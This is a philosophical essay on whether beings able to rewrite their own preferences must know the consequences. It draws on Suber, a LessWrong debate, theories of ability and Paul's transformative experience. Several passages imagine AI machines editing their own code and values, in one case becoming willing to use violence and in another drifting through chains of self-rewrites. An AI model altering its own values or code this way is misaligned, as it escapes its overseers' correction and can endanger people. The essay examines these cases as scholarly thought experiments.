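# Does the Ability to Change One's Preferences Bring Knowledge of the Consequences?

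## Suber's warning and the reply to it

A preference is a disposition to favour one outcome over another, such as tea over coffee or a quiet life over a famous one. Preferences change, usually without anyone planning it. Many of these changes only reflect new information. A woman who takes the bus because she thinks it is faster than the train will switch once she sees the timetable, but she still wants to get home early. Sometimes the underlying preference itself changes, and she stops caring about getting home early. Philosophers call such underlying preferences fundamental, because the person does not derive them from anything else she wants.

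People have little direct control over their fundamental preferences. Suppose some being did have such control, such as a person with far better drugs and surgery than today's or a machine that could edit its own program. Would that being also have to know what the changes would do to it?

Suber (2002), in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, expected the ability to change one's preferences to arrive well before knowledge of the consequences. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, replied that having the ability without the knowledge is close to impossible.

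Suber, a philosopher at Earlham College, wrote the essay for a 2002 collection that was never published, and first posted it online on 30 November 2001. His subject was paternalism, limiting people's freedom for their own good. He asked whether anyone may stop an intelligent machine with all the marks of a person from reprogramming itself when doing so might harm it. The claim about knowledge takes up only the opening pages, but the ethical problem depends heavily on it, because others would have much less reason to intervene if the machine knew exactly what it was doing to itself.

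### First- and second-order desires

Suber borrows a distinction that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew in 1971 between first-order desires, which are desires to do something, and second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. An alcoholic may want a drink and also want not to want it. The two levels can also agree. For example, a pianist may want to play and want to keep wanting to play, perhaps more strongly than now.

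Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. Lecture notes from Pomona College on his paper give his example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt reserved the term "second-order volition" for the further wish that a particular desire be the one that moves a person to act. The doctor has no such wish about the craving. An unwilling addict does have a second-order volition, because he wants the craving not to move him to take the drug, but he takes it anyway.

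The doctor's case matters to anyone who plans to change their own preferences, because it shows that a request for a craving is incomplete unless it specifies how strong the craving should be. If the craving is strong enough to make the doctor take the drug, the doctor gets the desire they asked for and also a habit they never wanted.

Suber uses "desire" broadly, to include values, preferences and standards. When he writes that a machine desires something, he means that all its conflicting tendencies and norms, on balance, favour that thing. This is very close to an overall preference. On this definition, a machine rewriting its desires could change its moral principles as well as its tastes.

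### Deep changes and precise tools

Coffee makes people more alert for an hour or two but doesn't otherwise change them, so Suber puts caffeine and ginkgo biloba at the shallow end of self-modification. He puts changes to the structures that produce a mind's thoughts and desires at the deep end. His examples are knowing at a glance, without counting, that a couple of hundred objects are on a table; putting chosen memories permanently out of reach; switching off hearing as easily as shutting one's eyes; believing anything as soon as one wishes to; and growing a second personality. He adds that some of these may be impossible.

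Suber leaves open where education and habit belong on this scale. They can fix a way of thinking so firmly that no further education will change it, but some structures can be changed only by surgery. He does hold that a machine modifies itself whenever it seeks out the change, even if it asks another machine to reprogram it or buys a patch. By the same rule, a patient who asks a surgeon to operate on her desires is engaged in deep self-modification.

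The depth of a change is separate from the precision of the tool that makes it. Brain surgery is crude and programming is precise, but both can make deep or shallow changes. Human beings have always had some crude ways of changing themselves deeply. Tools that can make deep changes precisely are new, and in Suber's view programmable machines are the first things to have them.

### Suber's argument

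Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. A precise tool for changing a mind is one thing, and knowledge of where and how to apply it is another. A being can have the tool and lack the knowledge.
2. It is easier to manipulate the parts of a brain than to understand a brain.
3. A machine's mind depends on its code, and a machine with access to that code can edit it with perfect precision.
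4. The code of a mind is about as hard to understand as a mind, and a machine's mind will probably be no simpler than a human one.
5. Therefore precise tools will probably arrive long before precise knowledge of how to use them, and machines will probably reach that condition before people do.

Suber separates tools from knowledge when he explains why people cannot yet redesign themselves. Their instruments are crude, and they know little about where to apply them or even which effects are physically possible. Medicine might improve the instruments without supplying the knowledge. Suber thinks this is "very likely", and the only reason he gives is that "manipulating brain components is easier than understanding brains". He treats the point as more or less obvious and moves on to machines.

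Suber says that all of an AI's mental and personal characteristics "supervene" on its code, meaning that the mind cannot differ unless the code does. Whoever controls the code therefore controls, in principle, everything about the mind except what the hardware and the limits of computation rule out. The "perfect precision" in the third premise is precision in editing text, such as deleting one parenthesis and leaving every other character unchanged. It does not extend to the edit's effects on the machine, and Suber lists deleting a parenthesis by mistake among the things that could cripple the machine instantly.

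Suber expects the code to be hard to understand because he sees no reason why a machine mind should be less complex than a human one, and human programmers already struggle to understand programs far simpler than a mind. He grants that machines could read their own source code, whereas no brain can read its own, and that they may be less opaque to themselves than people are. He even allows that such a machine could work out in detail, and with good proof, which of its features it could control. But a machine might know that it can revise its sense of humour without knowing which revision would improve it.

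A machine able to read and revise its code could probably find out in reasonable time how to enlarge its memory or lengthen its attention span. But Suber doubts that it could find even helpful revisions for learning foreign languages faster or making funnier jokes without a great deal of trial and error. Presumably this is because memory size is a quantity set in a definite place in the program, while being funny depends on much of the mind working together. He writes that trial and error on one's own code is about as hazardous as trial and error in brain surgery.

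In his main thought experiment, Suber asks the reader to imagine a machine that can "read, understand, and revise" its own code, with every revision taking effect at once. If "understand" meant knowing how each revision would turn out, the passage would undermine his argument. The essay is consistent if the word means what it means for a programmer, who can explain what each line does and still be surprised by what the whole program does after an edit.

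A human alcoholic can easily find out what to do, since regimens such as Alcoholics Anonymous have some record of success, but struggles to find the will to keep it up day after day. Suber expects the reverse for a machine. Finding out which changes to its code would reduce the craving would be daunting, but the rest would be long, almost clerical work. Even then, knowledge would not guarantee a change. If the finished revisions sat in a file and the machine had only to press a button to apply them, it would not press the button as long as it wanted to drink more than it wanted to stop.

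A machine that changes itself carelessly could damage its preferences, among other things. Suber imagines one that tries to become less narcissistic and ends up willing to use violence to get what it wants. His other cases include a botched cure for migraine and a chain of rewrites in which each new desire prompts the next.

Suber hedges his conclusion that the tools for self-modification will come before the knowledge to use them safely. He calls this order "very likely" for people, and says that for machines it is "at least possible" and "seems likely". Machines seem destined to have the tools before they, or we, have precise self-knowledge, but he calls this an "ominous but contingent fact of history", so his argument doesn't rule out a mind that understands itself first and gets the tools later. He adds that if knowledge catches up with the tools, machines may modify themselves more often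 and at less risk. A single agent that knew exactly what it was doing would therefore not refute him.

Suber's argument is also limited to intelligent machines whose software is a readable, editable text. One objection is that networks of simple connected units tolerate small changes without breaking down. Suber replies that a machine could go well beyond adjusting the connections and rewrite the commands that create and govern the network.

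### The commenter's reply

The commenter was answering a post that quoted long extracts from the essay, including the sentence about brain components and the narcissistic machine. On the commenter's diagnosis, people go wrong by picturing some magical box that alters their preferences for them. They should picture themselves making the alteration, in a more enlightened state than their present one. A being that could really rewrite its preferences would almost certainly know how its old and new preferences worked. Four claims support this or back it up:

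(a) Apart from crude cases, being able to alter one's preferences and understanding the consequences of altering them are the same thing.

(b) Preferences are extremely complicated, so anyone who understands how to cause and manipulate them with great precision has little left to understand.

(c) Hardly anyone would accept a modification without high confidence in its result, experiments aside.

(d) If a change did happen by accident, the changed person would be glad of it.

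The boldest claim is that the ability and the understanding are identical. If that is right, neither can come before the other. The commenter makes an exception for a "very crude sense" of altering preferences, then adds that people already have the crude ability and that experience therefore counts against Suber. It is not obvious how it does, since Suber says much the same about drugs and surgery in his opening paragraphs, and his forecast concerns precise tools.

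Claim (b) replaces the identity with a close connection. Both writers start from the fact that minds are very complicated, but they draw opposite conclusions. Suber infers that understanding will lag behind the tools, while the commenter infers that nobody will have the tools until the understanding is nearly complete. The disagreement can be traced to the word "precision".

Suber uses "precision" to mean that a machine can change one chosen character of its code and no other, while the commenter uses it to mean that a person can acquire one chosen desire and no other. A machine with a text editor and access to its own source code meets Suber's standard immediately, but it might take centuries to meet the commenter's.

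Claim (c) concerns conduct, so it could be true even if Suber is right that the ability to change preferences comes before knowledge of the consequences. A being with little knowledge might simply choose not to use the ability. The commenter also proposes a rule for using it, which is to modify a preference when it contradicts another preference or conflicts with the way the world has to be, or when stretching it would allow more fulfilment.

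In (d), the commenter turns from knowledge to how a mistake would be judged. The commenter offers this point as an answer to the hardest version of the worry, in which some uncertainty is unavoidable, but expects that uncertainty to be small. Before the change, the commenter would still try to avoid mistakes and would want safeguards against them. Afterwards, the commenter would judge the result by the new preferences and see a mistake as a happy accident. Suber anticipated this reply, at least in outline, since he counts only the consent that a being gives before a change.

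The reply also covers less than Suber's warning does. Suber's "deep structure" includes memory, attention, hearing and wit, while the commenter discusses only preferences. A machine that ruined its own hearing through ignorance would support Suber's warning without contradicting the commenter.

### Three readings of "must"

The reply, in short, is that a mind able to rewrite its preferences must know what the rewriting will do. "Must" can mean three different things here, and different evidence bears on each.

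The claim may be true by definition, with knowing the consequences being part of what "being able to change one's preferences" means, just as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. Claim (a) comes closest to this reading. No experiment could refute the claim, because a being that rewrote its desires blindly would not count as having the ability. But the claim would then protect no one. A machine could still edit its code in ignorance and end up wanting something dreadful, even if we didn't call that being able to change its preferences.

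Or "must" may describe any agent that can choose its result. A cook who can make a soufflé whenever a guest orders one must know something about what her actions do to eggs. Likewise, an agent that can reliably give itself the new preference it chooses must know at least which act produces which preference. Claim (b) makes most sense on this reading. Suber could accept much of it, since he holds that machines will need understanding before they can use their tools "effectively and safely to achieve the ends they desire". But it leaves open how much the agent has to know. The cook can make the soufflé without knowing any chemistry or how the dish will affect a guest's digestion.

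Finally, "must" may concern the order in which abilities and knowledge arrive. On this reading, no being, or hardly any, will get precise tools for rewriting its preferences before it knows what those tools do. Suber denies this claim, which is about history and engineering. A single being with the tools but without the knowledge would refute the strict version, "no being". Judging the weaker version, "hardly any", requires looking at how such tools develop in brains and in machines.

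A being that cannot choose the result of editing its preferences can still make the edit. So even if reliably choosing one's preferences takes knowledge, it doesn't follow that ignorant beings will not rewrite themselves, though the two claims are easy to confuse. Another participant in the same LessWrong discussion came close to this point by asking why the ability to modify oneself should include the ability to modify oneself arbitrarily.

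## What it means to be able to change a preference

Maisy wants to open a safe. She can dial any combination, including the right one, but she doesn't know which one is right. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, argues that she can open the safe in a weaker sense of "can" but not in a stronger one.

Maisy can open the safe in the weaker sense, since one of the things she is free to do would open it. She can't open it in the stronger sense, because she doesn't know which one, so deciding to open the safe wouldn't lead her to open it. Schwarz calls the weaker ability "effective" and the stronger one "transparent". An agent can do something effectively if some decision available to her would cause her to do it. To do it transparently, she must also know which decision that is.

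Schwarz thinks the stronger sense matters because people give each other advice. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, a friend who knew the combination could sensibly tell Maisy to dial it, but telling her to open the safe would be useless. Telling Suber's alcoholic machine to rewrite itself so that it no longer wants to drink would be just as useless.

*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) describes a woman called Lizzie on a plane that is falling fast. One of a hundred buttons on the console turns on the autopilot, and the others ignite the fuel. The crew asks whether anyone can turn on the autopilot. Lizzie says she can, although she has no idea which button does it, and the crew would rightly hold that answer against her. On the paper's account, a person can do something if there is a "practically available" action such that, if she tried it, she would do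 the thing. An action normally counts as available only if she knows it is a way of doing the thing, and Lizzie doesn't know this about any button.

They can also be read so that only the facts count. In a milder version of the story, one button wins a prize, and a bystander who knows it is the seventh can truly say that Lizzie is able to win, since she only has to push it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that the account never explains "practically available" without relying on some notion of ability, so it is incomplete as a general theory. The contrast between Lizzie and the bystander doesn't depend on such an explanation.

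### Physical and targeted ability

The same distinction applies to preferences. An agent has physical ability if it can do something that will change its preferences, whether or not it knows how they will change. It has targeted ability if it can choose a particular change in its preferences and reliably bring it about.

A being may be able to make itself want something different without being able to make itself want any particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. He can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but he can't pick a red one on request, or a black one.

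Much of the dispute between Suber and the LessWrong commenter depends on which kind of ability is meant. Physical ability to change a preference does not bring knowledge of the consequences. For example, anyone can hit a person on the head, which may change what that person wants, without knowing what the change will be. If the commenter meant targeted ability, the claim is close to true, but it does not refute Suber's forecast, because the precise tools he expects to come first would give machines only physical ability over their desires.

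It is harder to say how much knowledge comes with targeted ability. Mandelkern and colleagues hold that ability entails know-how, because a person who is able to do something must know of some action that would do it. Some philosophers dispute this. Even if it is right, the knowledge can be as slight as that of a cook who makes soufflés without knowing any chemistry. Some theorists argue that precise control of a complicated system also requires a model of that system, but the meaning of "able" doesn't settle whether they are right.

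Knowledge can also exist without the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but still seems to know how to ski, and can teach it. A neurologist might know which change in the brain would end a craving but lack any instrument to make it. This counts against the commenter's boldest claim, that the ability and the understanding are the same thing. Some philosophers reply that the instructor keeps the ability in a looser sense, since she could still ski in other circumstances. That sense is little help here, because the question concerns beings that can actually make the change.

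### Plans that work and plans known to work

Logicians have made Maisy's predicament exact. Let K mean "the agent knows that", and let φ(x) mean "plan x achieves the goal". *Strategically knowing how* (2017) contrasts two formulas:

- K∃x φ(x): the agent knows that some plan works.
- ∃x Kφ(x): there is a plan that the agent knows to work.

Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. A doctor who has no diagnostic test may know that some treatment would cure the patient but not which one, and so have only *de dicto* knowledge. An agent can lack even that. *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015) notes that agents may have abilities they don't realise they have.

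*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) uses a two-player game to illustrate the gap between having a winning move and knowing which move it is. Player A picks 0 or 1, and player B then does the same without knowing A's choice. A wins if the numbers match, and B wins if they differ. B knows that one of her two moves will win, but she doesn't know which.

*Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) has separate operators for having a strategy and for knowing how. For a single agent, the two conditions come to this:

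- An agent in situation w has a strategy for a goal if there is some strategy s that leads from w only to situations where the goal holds.
- The agent knows how to achieve the goal if there is some strategy s that leads only to such situations from w and from every other situation that the agent can't tell apart from w.

For all Maisy knows, the safe could have any of ten billion ten-digit combinations. Entering the right one would open it, but no single sequence works for every combination it might have. She therefore has a strategy for opening the safe but doesn't know how to open it.

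*Representing Strategies* (2016) explains why it isn't enough to require that an agent follow what logicians call a uniform strategy, which means doing the same thing in all the situations she can't tell apart. Maisy could resolve to dial 448-961-5237 whichever safe she was facing. That strategy is uniform and would open her safe, but she has no way of recognising it as the one that would.

An agent that knows only that some edit to its code would remove a craving is in Maisy's position. It has *de dicto* knowledge, but targeted ability normally requires *de re* knowledge.

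### Ten switches

A small example shows how an agent could get from one kind of knowledge to the other. Suppose ten on/off switches determine an agent's preferences, and exactly one of their 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings removes a craving. The agent can move every switch but doesn't know which setting removes the craving.

A blind first try succeeds with probability 1/1,024, or slightly less than 0.1 percent. If the agent goes through the settings in random order without repeating any, the right one is equally likely to come up at any point from the first try to the last. The average number of tries is therefore (1 + 1,024)/2 = 512.5. (Both figures count the agent's present setting as a candidate. Crossing it off makes almost no difference.)

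In one sense the agent had a plan from the start that was bound to work, which was to try everything. Maisy could also try every combination, but at one every ten seconds this would take her more than 3,000 years. Trying everything also works only if mistakes do no lasting harm. Schwarz describes a woman, Dotty, in a room with three doors, one of them unlocked. If she tries a locked door, an alarm rings and the unlocked door locks as well, so she can get out only by luck. A machine whose first bad edit might leave it unable to make another is in much the same position.

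Now suppose that each switch acts independently and that the agent can feel its effect. Moving a switch to its right position weakens the craving, and moving it to its wrong position strengthens it. The agent flips the first switch and waits. If the craving weakens, it leaves the switch alone, and if the craving grows, it puts the switch back. It does the same with each of the other switches, and after ten tests every switch is in its right position.

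The agent began with a procedure but didn't know what any of the switches did. Feedback and the independence of the parts made up for that missing knowledge. A diagnostic test does the same for the doctor, who can plan to test first and then give the treatment the result indicates.

Feedback is not enough by itself. If only one setting changes the craving, the agent will need 512.5 tries on average to find it, even though it sees the result of each try. Independent switches don't help either if the agent can't tell how they affect the craving.

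Real minds probably fall somewhere between these extremes, with parts that work in groups. Suppose the switches come in groups of k, the craving weakens only when a whole group is right, and the agent knows which switches belong together. Each group has 2ᵏ settings, including its current one, so the agent needs at most 2ᵏ − 1 tests per group and (10/k) × (2ᵏ − 1) in total. These limits are 10 tests for single switches, 15 for pairs, 62 for groups of five, and 1,023 for one group of ten.

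How much an agent must know before making a change depends heavily on how its mind is put together. In Suber's examples, memory size may be something like a single switch, while a sense of humour is more like a very large group of switches.

The agent also learns only about the effects it watches for in the tests. If the fourth switch controls both the craving and how much the agent cares about its friends, ten tests for craving may never reveal the second effect.

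### Precision and depth

Suber distinguishes the precision of a tool from the depth of the change it makes, and targeted ability is different from both. The agent can set each of the ten switches exactly as it chooses, so the tool is perfectly precise. Together the switches determine everything the agent wants, so the changes can be as deep as preferences go. But without feedback, the agent can't choose to lose its craving, so it lacks targeted ability.

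A person can also have targeted ability when the tool is crude and the change is shallow. A glass of wine acts on much of the brain at once and wears off in a few hours, but a shy guest who wants to care less about being watched may know from long experience that one glass will have that effect.

### Pills and sliders

A person can change a preference with a tool that depends on someone else's knowledge. Suppose a chemist makes a pill that reliably ends the craving for alcohol. A drinker who has the pill and a trustworthy label has targeted ability over her craving, even if she knows no chemistry. If the pill is mixed with 99 others in an unlabelled box, she has only physical ability, like Lizzie.

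The drinker might have only one pill and wrongly believe that it doesn't work. In Schwarz's simpler version of Dotty's story, Dotty is in a room whose only door is unlocked, but she believes it is locked. Schwarz says that she can still open it simply by deciding to, because she knows what she would have to do if opening it were in her power at all. By the same reasoning, the drinker can end her craving, since she knows which pill she would have to take if any pill could do it. An agent could therefore have targeted ability over a preference while believing that she had no such ability.

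The drinker might also know that the pill works but be unable to bring herself to swallow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Keith Lehrer's case of a man who can't touch small red sweets because of a pathological aversion, although he would take one if he chose to. Suber's machine only has to press a button to apply its finished cure, but if its desire to drink is strong enough, it may be similarly unable to do so, and more knowledge wouldn't help.

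Mandik's *Sliders*, a story written as a letter from the future, describes a brain implant that gives people nearly perfect control over their moods and other mental states, which they set on a scale from 1 to 100. Someone whose happiness is at 40 moves it to 60 and feels better. Another user, about to ask the boss for a raise, sets courage to 70, decides that this is too much swagger and lowers it to 67. The user can adjust it again during the conversation. Neither of them needs to know anything about the brain, because each feeling has its own control and the effect is immediate. The implant can also change preferences. During economic simulations, users alter their own shopping preferences, with disastrous effects on the simulated economy.

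One test subject has willpower set to almost 100 when the idea of walking across North America comes up. The subject sets off at once without proper shoes, doesn't stop for blisters or a sprained ankle, and dies at the finishing line on what the story calls "bloody stumps".

Whether the walker had targeted ability depends on how one describes the change. Schwarz gives the example of Charley, who can play the Moonlight Sonata but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. Charley can play what is in fact Eddie's favourite, but he can't play it under that description. The walker could likewise choose "willpower near 100" and get it, but "enough willpower to finish what is worth finishing" was not an option on the dial, and the walker may not have known which number came closest to it.

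Later in the story, hackers split each slider into four finer ones, then split those again, until there are no ordinary words left for the labels and symbols for several million states of mind replace them. A user can still set one of these sliders to exactly 63, but if nobody can say what 63 feels like or leads to, the user controls only a number, not anything they could have wanted in advance.

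The story shows that a user can have exact control and still be deeply ignorant without contradiction, though as fiction it is not evidence that anyone could build the implant. The commenter could fairly answer that the engineers must have known a great deal, but even they discovered several of the dangers only by experimenting on prisoners.

### Changing a preference without a tool

If people could change a preference just by deciding to, targeted ability might take no more knowledge than raising an arm, which people can do without knowing anatomy. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks something like this can happen, because having certain preferences makes them harder to satisfy.

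In an example from *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), a man with many marbles is tired of guarding them from someone who wants as many as possible. He offers that person five marbles on condition that they come to want exactly five. If they still want more, they get none. Giving up the original preference is therefore the best choice by that preference's own standard.

In a puzzle that MacIntosh takes from Gregory Kavka, a person is offered a million dollars tonight if, by then, they want to drink a temporarily nauseating poison tomorrow. They need not drink it to collect the money. It is easy to see why they would benefit from acquiring this desire, but much harder to see how they could acquire it. An obvious objection is that their present aversion to nausea will block the new desire. MacIntosh replies that this assumes it is rational to keep the aversion, which is the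 point at issue. He claims that a preference would change automatically once the person saw that changing it would help satisfy it, much as beliefs change to fit new evidence.

That claim is about rational agents, and MacIntosh supports it with an argument, not an observed case. Cravings seem to count against it, since many alcoholics see clearly that they would be better off without the desire to drink but still have it. MacIntosh could reply that addicts are not fully rational, but then his claim may apply to few actual people. Even an agent that fit the claim perfectly could not adopt any preference it liked, because its preferences would change only in ways that served the ones it already had.

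MacIntosh adds that if seeing the advantage doesn't change the preference, a person may still be able to change it with a pill, reward conditioning, hypnotherapy or different company. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) similarly argues that even if people get their basic preferences only from heredity and conditioning, it may be rational to arrange the conditioning. But anyone who changes a preference in this way is again using a tool. A man who takes up with ambitious friends in the hope of becoming ambitious needs some idea of what such friends do to people like him.

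## What there is to know about the consequences

A man who takes up with ambitious friends may correctly predict that he will become ambitious and still be surprised when he stops visiting his mother. He knew one consequence of the change and missed another. An agent that is about to change a preference might want to know any of these things:

- which preference will result
- what else in its mind will alter
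- how it will then act
- what having the new preference will be like
- which further changes it will go on to choose
- how good or bad all of this is

### The machine that tried to be less narcissistic

Suber doesn't explain how his machine goes from wanting to be less narcissistic to being willing to use violence, but one way is easy to imagine. Suppose the machine constantly seeks admiration. It finds and deletes the code that makes it want to be admired.

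The machine may have correctly predicted that it would no longer want admiration. But the wish to be admired had also restrained its other aims, since few people admire a bully, and without that wish nothing restrains them. If "preference" means the particular wish the machine edited, the machine knew which preference would result. But if the word means a desire in Suber's broad sense, the balance of all the machine's tendencies, it didn't know, because it hadn't foreseen that the balance would favour violence.

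Other parts of the machine's mind may have changed too. Perhaps the deleted code also helped it notice how people were reacting to it, and now it misses signs of fear. That would be a side effect of an edit the machine meant to make. Suber distinguishes side effects from accidents, such as a slip of the finger on the keyboard. Knowing what an edit will do helps the machine avoid side effects but not slips, because a slip results in a different edit from the one it studied.

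The machine's actions will depend on its circumstances as well as its mind. A machine that is willing to use violence may never use any if people always give it what it wants, so it might seem harmless for years until somebody refuses.

Suber supposes that his machines have feelings and that they might bring depression, coldness or numbness on themselves. The violent machine might live in a constant rage, or it might feel calmer than ever before. It could have foreseen every blow it would strike without knowing whether it would feel rage or calm.

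If the machine still feels some guilt about the violence, it might edit itself again to delete the guilt. The original machine, which only wanted to be nicer, would never have chosen this second edit. Suber thinks a machine whose desire to do something is stronger than its desire to be rid of that desire might do much the same, and remove the weaker desire if it caused guilt or hesitation. He also allows that such a machine may have no interest in modifying itself.

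Finally, the machine might want to know how good the result would be. The original machine would be appalled by it, but the edited one might be delighted, because they would judge by different standards. They could disagree about this even if they agreed about every other consequence. Suber thinks an unexpected change of desire can be a form of learning that deserves respect. He describes another machine that sets out to find the secret of joy and decides, like some Greek sages, that tranquillity is better.

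### Migraines and chains of desires

In another of Suber's examples, a machine operates on itself to cure its migraines but botches the operation. Afterwards it can't stop creating the conditions that bring them on, though it finds them as painful as ever.

This machine already knew what a migraine was like, but it failed to foresee how it would behave. It may even "desire" migraines in Suber's broad sense, since its tendencies on balance produce them, although it hates having them. An agent can therefore know exactly how an outcome feels and still be badly wrong about whether it will pursue that outcome after an edit.

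Suber also describes a chain of changes he calls "desire surfing". A machine that wants A revises its code to get A, and as a side effect it comes to want B. It then revises its code to get B, and comes to want C. He sees no reason why the series should end, or why all the desires along the way should be harmless or acceptable by the machine's earlier standards.

To predict where such a chain leads, the machine has to know both what each edit does and which edit it will choose once it has different desires. The longer the chain, the more likely it is to make a mistake. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of predicting each step correctly, given that it got the earlier ones right. Its chance of predicting ten steps in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, and for twenty steps it is about 36 percent. A machine could also know exactly what its first edit will do without realising that it is starting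 a chain.

### Preferences as a separate part of the mind

A simple chess program might score positions by counting a rook as 5 points and a knight as 3. If a programmer raises the knight to 4, the program's preferences change, but its rules, memory and search method stay the same. The programmer knows what the new preference is and that nothing else has changed.

In an exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that a designed agent could have preferences that are separate from its memory, calculation and planning. Anyone studying the agent could then hold everything else fixed and ask how it would behave with different preferences. The agent itself might be able to simulate the new preferences without simulating its whole mind, which would take much more computation.

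The participant thought that people are different. Someone deciding how to revise their moral views during a philosophical discussion may be swayed by hunger, tiredness or a pleasant memory of the night before. If a person's preferences depend on their whole state of mind, there may be no separate part to edit. The participant suggested speaking of people modifying their minds rather than their preferences.

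In a mind like this, it is hard to predict the resulting preference without also predicting the side effects. Suppose a woman wants to worry less about money, and her worry depends on how well she sleeps, how vividly she imagines disasters and how much she trusts her husband. Worrying less will help her sleep better, which will reduce her worry further, so she can't predict how worried she will end up without predicting how she will sleep. In the chess program, by contrast, the value of a knight doesn't depend on anything else in the program.

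The commenter claimed, against Suber, that anyone who could manipulate preferences very precisely would have little left to understand. This is plausible for a tangled mind, where predicting one preference requires knowing about many other things, but much less plausible for an agent that stores its preferences in a table. A programmer can raise the value the chess program assigns to knights without knowing how it searches for moves.

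Even when preferences are separate, an edit can have wider effects later. The edited chess program will soon reach positions it would otherwise have avoided. An agent that learned from experience would learn different things in those positions, and after a year its beliefs might be very different from those of an unedited copy. Another participant in the exchange added that an agent with fixed and fully specified preferences might still not know everything that follows from them, just as someone can have the whole text of a program and not know whether it will ever stop.

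### Prediction, explanation and certainty

Being able to predict something is different from being able to explain it. People who lived by the sea could predict the tides long before Newton explained them. Geologists can often explain an earthquake afterwards, even though nobody could have said when it would happen. Similarly, a machine that had turned violent might study a record of the edits to its preferences and understand exactly what went wrong, but by then it might no longer object to being violent.

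An agent with targeted ability must be able to predict which act will produce which preference but, like the drinker with the labelled pill, it doesn't need to know why.

Explanation is most useful in untested situations. Suppose a machine knows that a certain edit removes the wish for admiration, but only because it has seen the edit work on similar machines. Once it has made a dozen other changes to itself, it has much less reason to expect the same result. If it knew why the edit worked, it could check whether the other changes would interfere.

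Requiring certainty would be unreasonable, since nobody is certain of the consequences of crossing a road. A well-founded probability is often enough to act on. Suppose an edit has cured 98 out of 100 similar machines of narcissism and made the other two violent. A machine with this evidence knows a good deal about the consequences of the edit, even though it doesn't know whether it will be cured or become violent.

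The standard way to use such evidence is to calculate expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total. If a cure is worth 10 to the machine and becoming violent is worth −1,000, the edit has an expected utility of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −10.2. If staying as it is is worth 0, the machine should not make the edit, even though it can be 98 percent confident that the edit would work.

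The calculation needs values as well as probabilities. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some changes the agent can't know the values until after making the change.

### Paul's vampires

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine having one chance to become a vampire. A single painless bite would make the change permanent. It would bring immortality, great strength and new kinds of sensation, but also a life of avoiding sunlight and drinking the blood of cows and chickens. All the reader's friends have done it and love it. They say they can't explain it to a human, who would have to become a vampire to know what it is like.

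Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches a person something they couldn't have learned without having that kind of experience. Her everyday example is tasting a durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people adore and others find repulsive. In her view, people can't learn its taste from a description. An experience is "personally transformative" if it greatly changes someone's core preferences or their sense of what it is like to be themselves. Tasting a durian is only epistemically transformative. Becoming a vampire would be transformative in both senses, and Paul thinks the same may be true of having a first child, or of gaining hearing from a cochlear implant after being deaf from birth.

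Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out the part of Paul's argument that concerns knowledge. Applied to the vampire, it runs like this:

1. Accepting the bite would give a person an experience that is epistemically transformative for them.
2. A person doesn't know in advance what an epistemically transformative experience will be like.
3. Someone who doesn't know what an experience will be like can't rationally judge how valuable it would be for them.
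4. Someone who can't judge the value of an outcome can't rationally choose between options when one of them leads to it.
5. Therefore nobody can rationally choose whether to become a vampire.

Premise 2 is true by definition, and Dougherty and colleagues find premise 4 highly plausible. They mainly object to premise 3, the claim that if you don't know how something feels, you don't know how good it is.

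Paul's own conclusion is more limited than the last line suggests. She rejects one method of choosing, in which people imagine how each possible future would feel and pick the one they like best. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, she argues that anyone who uses this method to decide whether to have a child is not choosing rationally, whatever they decide. She accepts that friends and scientists can offer some information, and that a person could decide by looking only at how people in general respond to the experience. But she finds deciding that way unsatisfying when the future at stake is one's own. She thinks it is best to choose according to whether one wants to discover who one will become.

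The change in preferences makes the choice even harder. The friends who recommend the bite have acquired the preferences of vampires. Paul describes a vegetarian neighbour who became a vampire against her will and now loves being one. Someone who accepts the bite because they expect to be equally happy afterwards is ignoring what they want now. They may not even know what they will want. In a passage that Dougherty and colleagues quote, Paul imagines a new vampire who can't stand chicken blood and craves human blood.

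### Learning from other people

Dougherty and colleagues reply that people can often estimate how valuable an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Most people have never undergone extreme torture, but they know enough to turn down an offer of a few dollars to undergo it.

They describe a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which offers an experience that hardly any customer has had before. Thousands of people have tried it, and all of them say they greatly valued it. A newcomer has excellent evidence that the experience will be good, but no idea what it will be like.

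People can also learn from watching others. Anyone who sees a dog chasing gulls along a beach and wagging its tail can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People can also learn from similar experiences of their own. Someone who hates soy sauce and anchovies has good reason to expect to dislike Vegemite, because it is also very salty and savoury.

If premise 3 were true, it would rule out far too many choices. A person who accepts an invitation to a first date has a small chance of becoming a parent as a result. If they can't assign a value to parenthood, they can't calculate the expected utility of going on the date. Almost every decision carries some chance of a new experience, so the same problem would arise for almost all of them.

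Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, makes a related objection. People considering having a child usually know a lot about what it will be like, because they have spent time with children and talked to parents. They lack only the exact feeling, and she doesn't see why that one gap should make a rational choice impossible. Friedman understands Paul to accept that people can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, although few have experienced it. Someone could conceivably find the mauling ecstatic, but nobody takes that possibility seriously.

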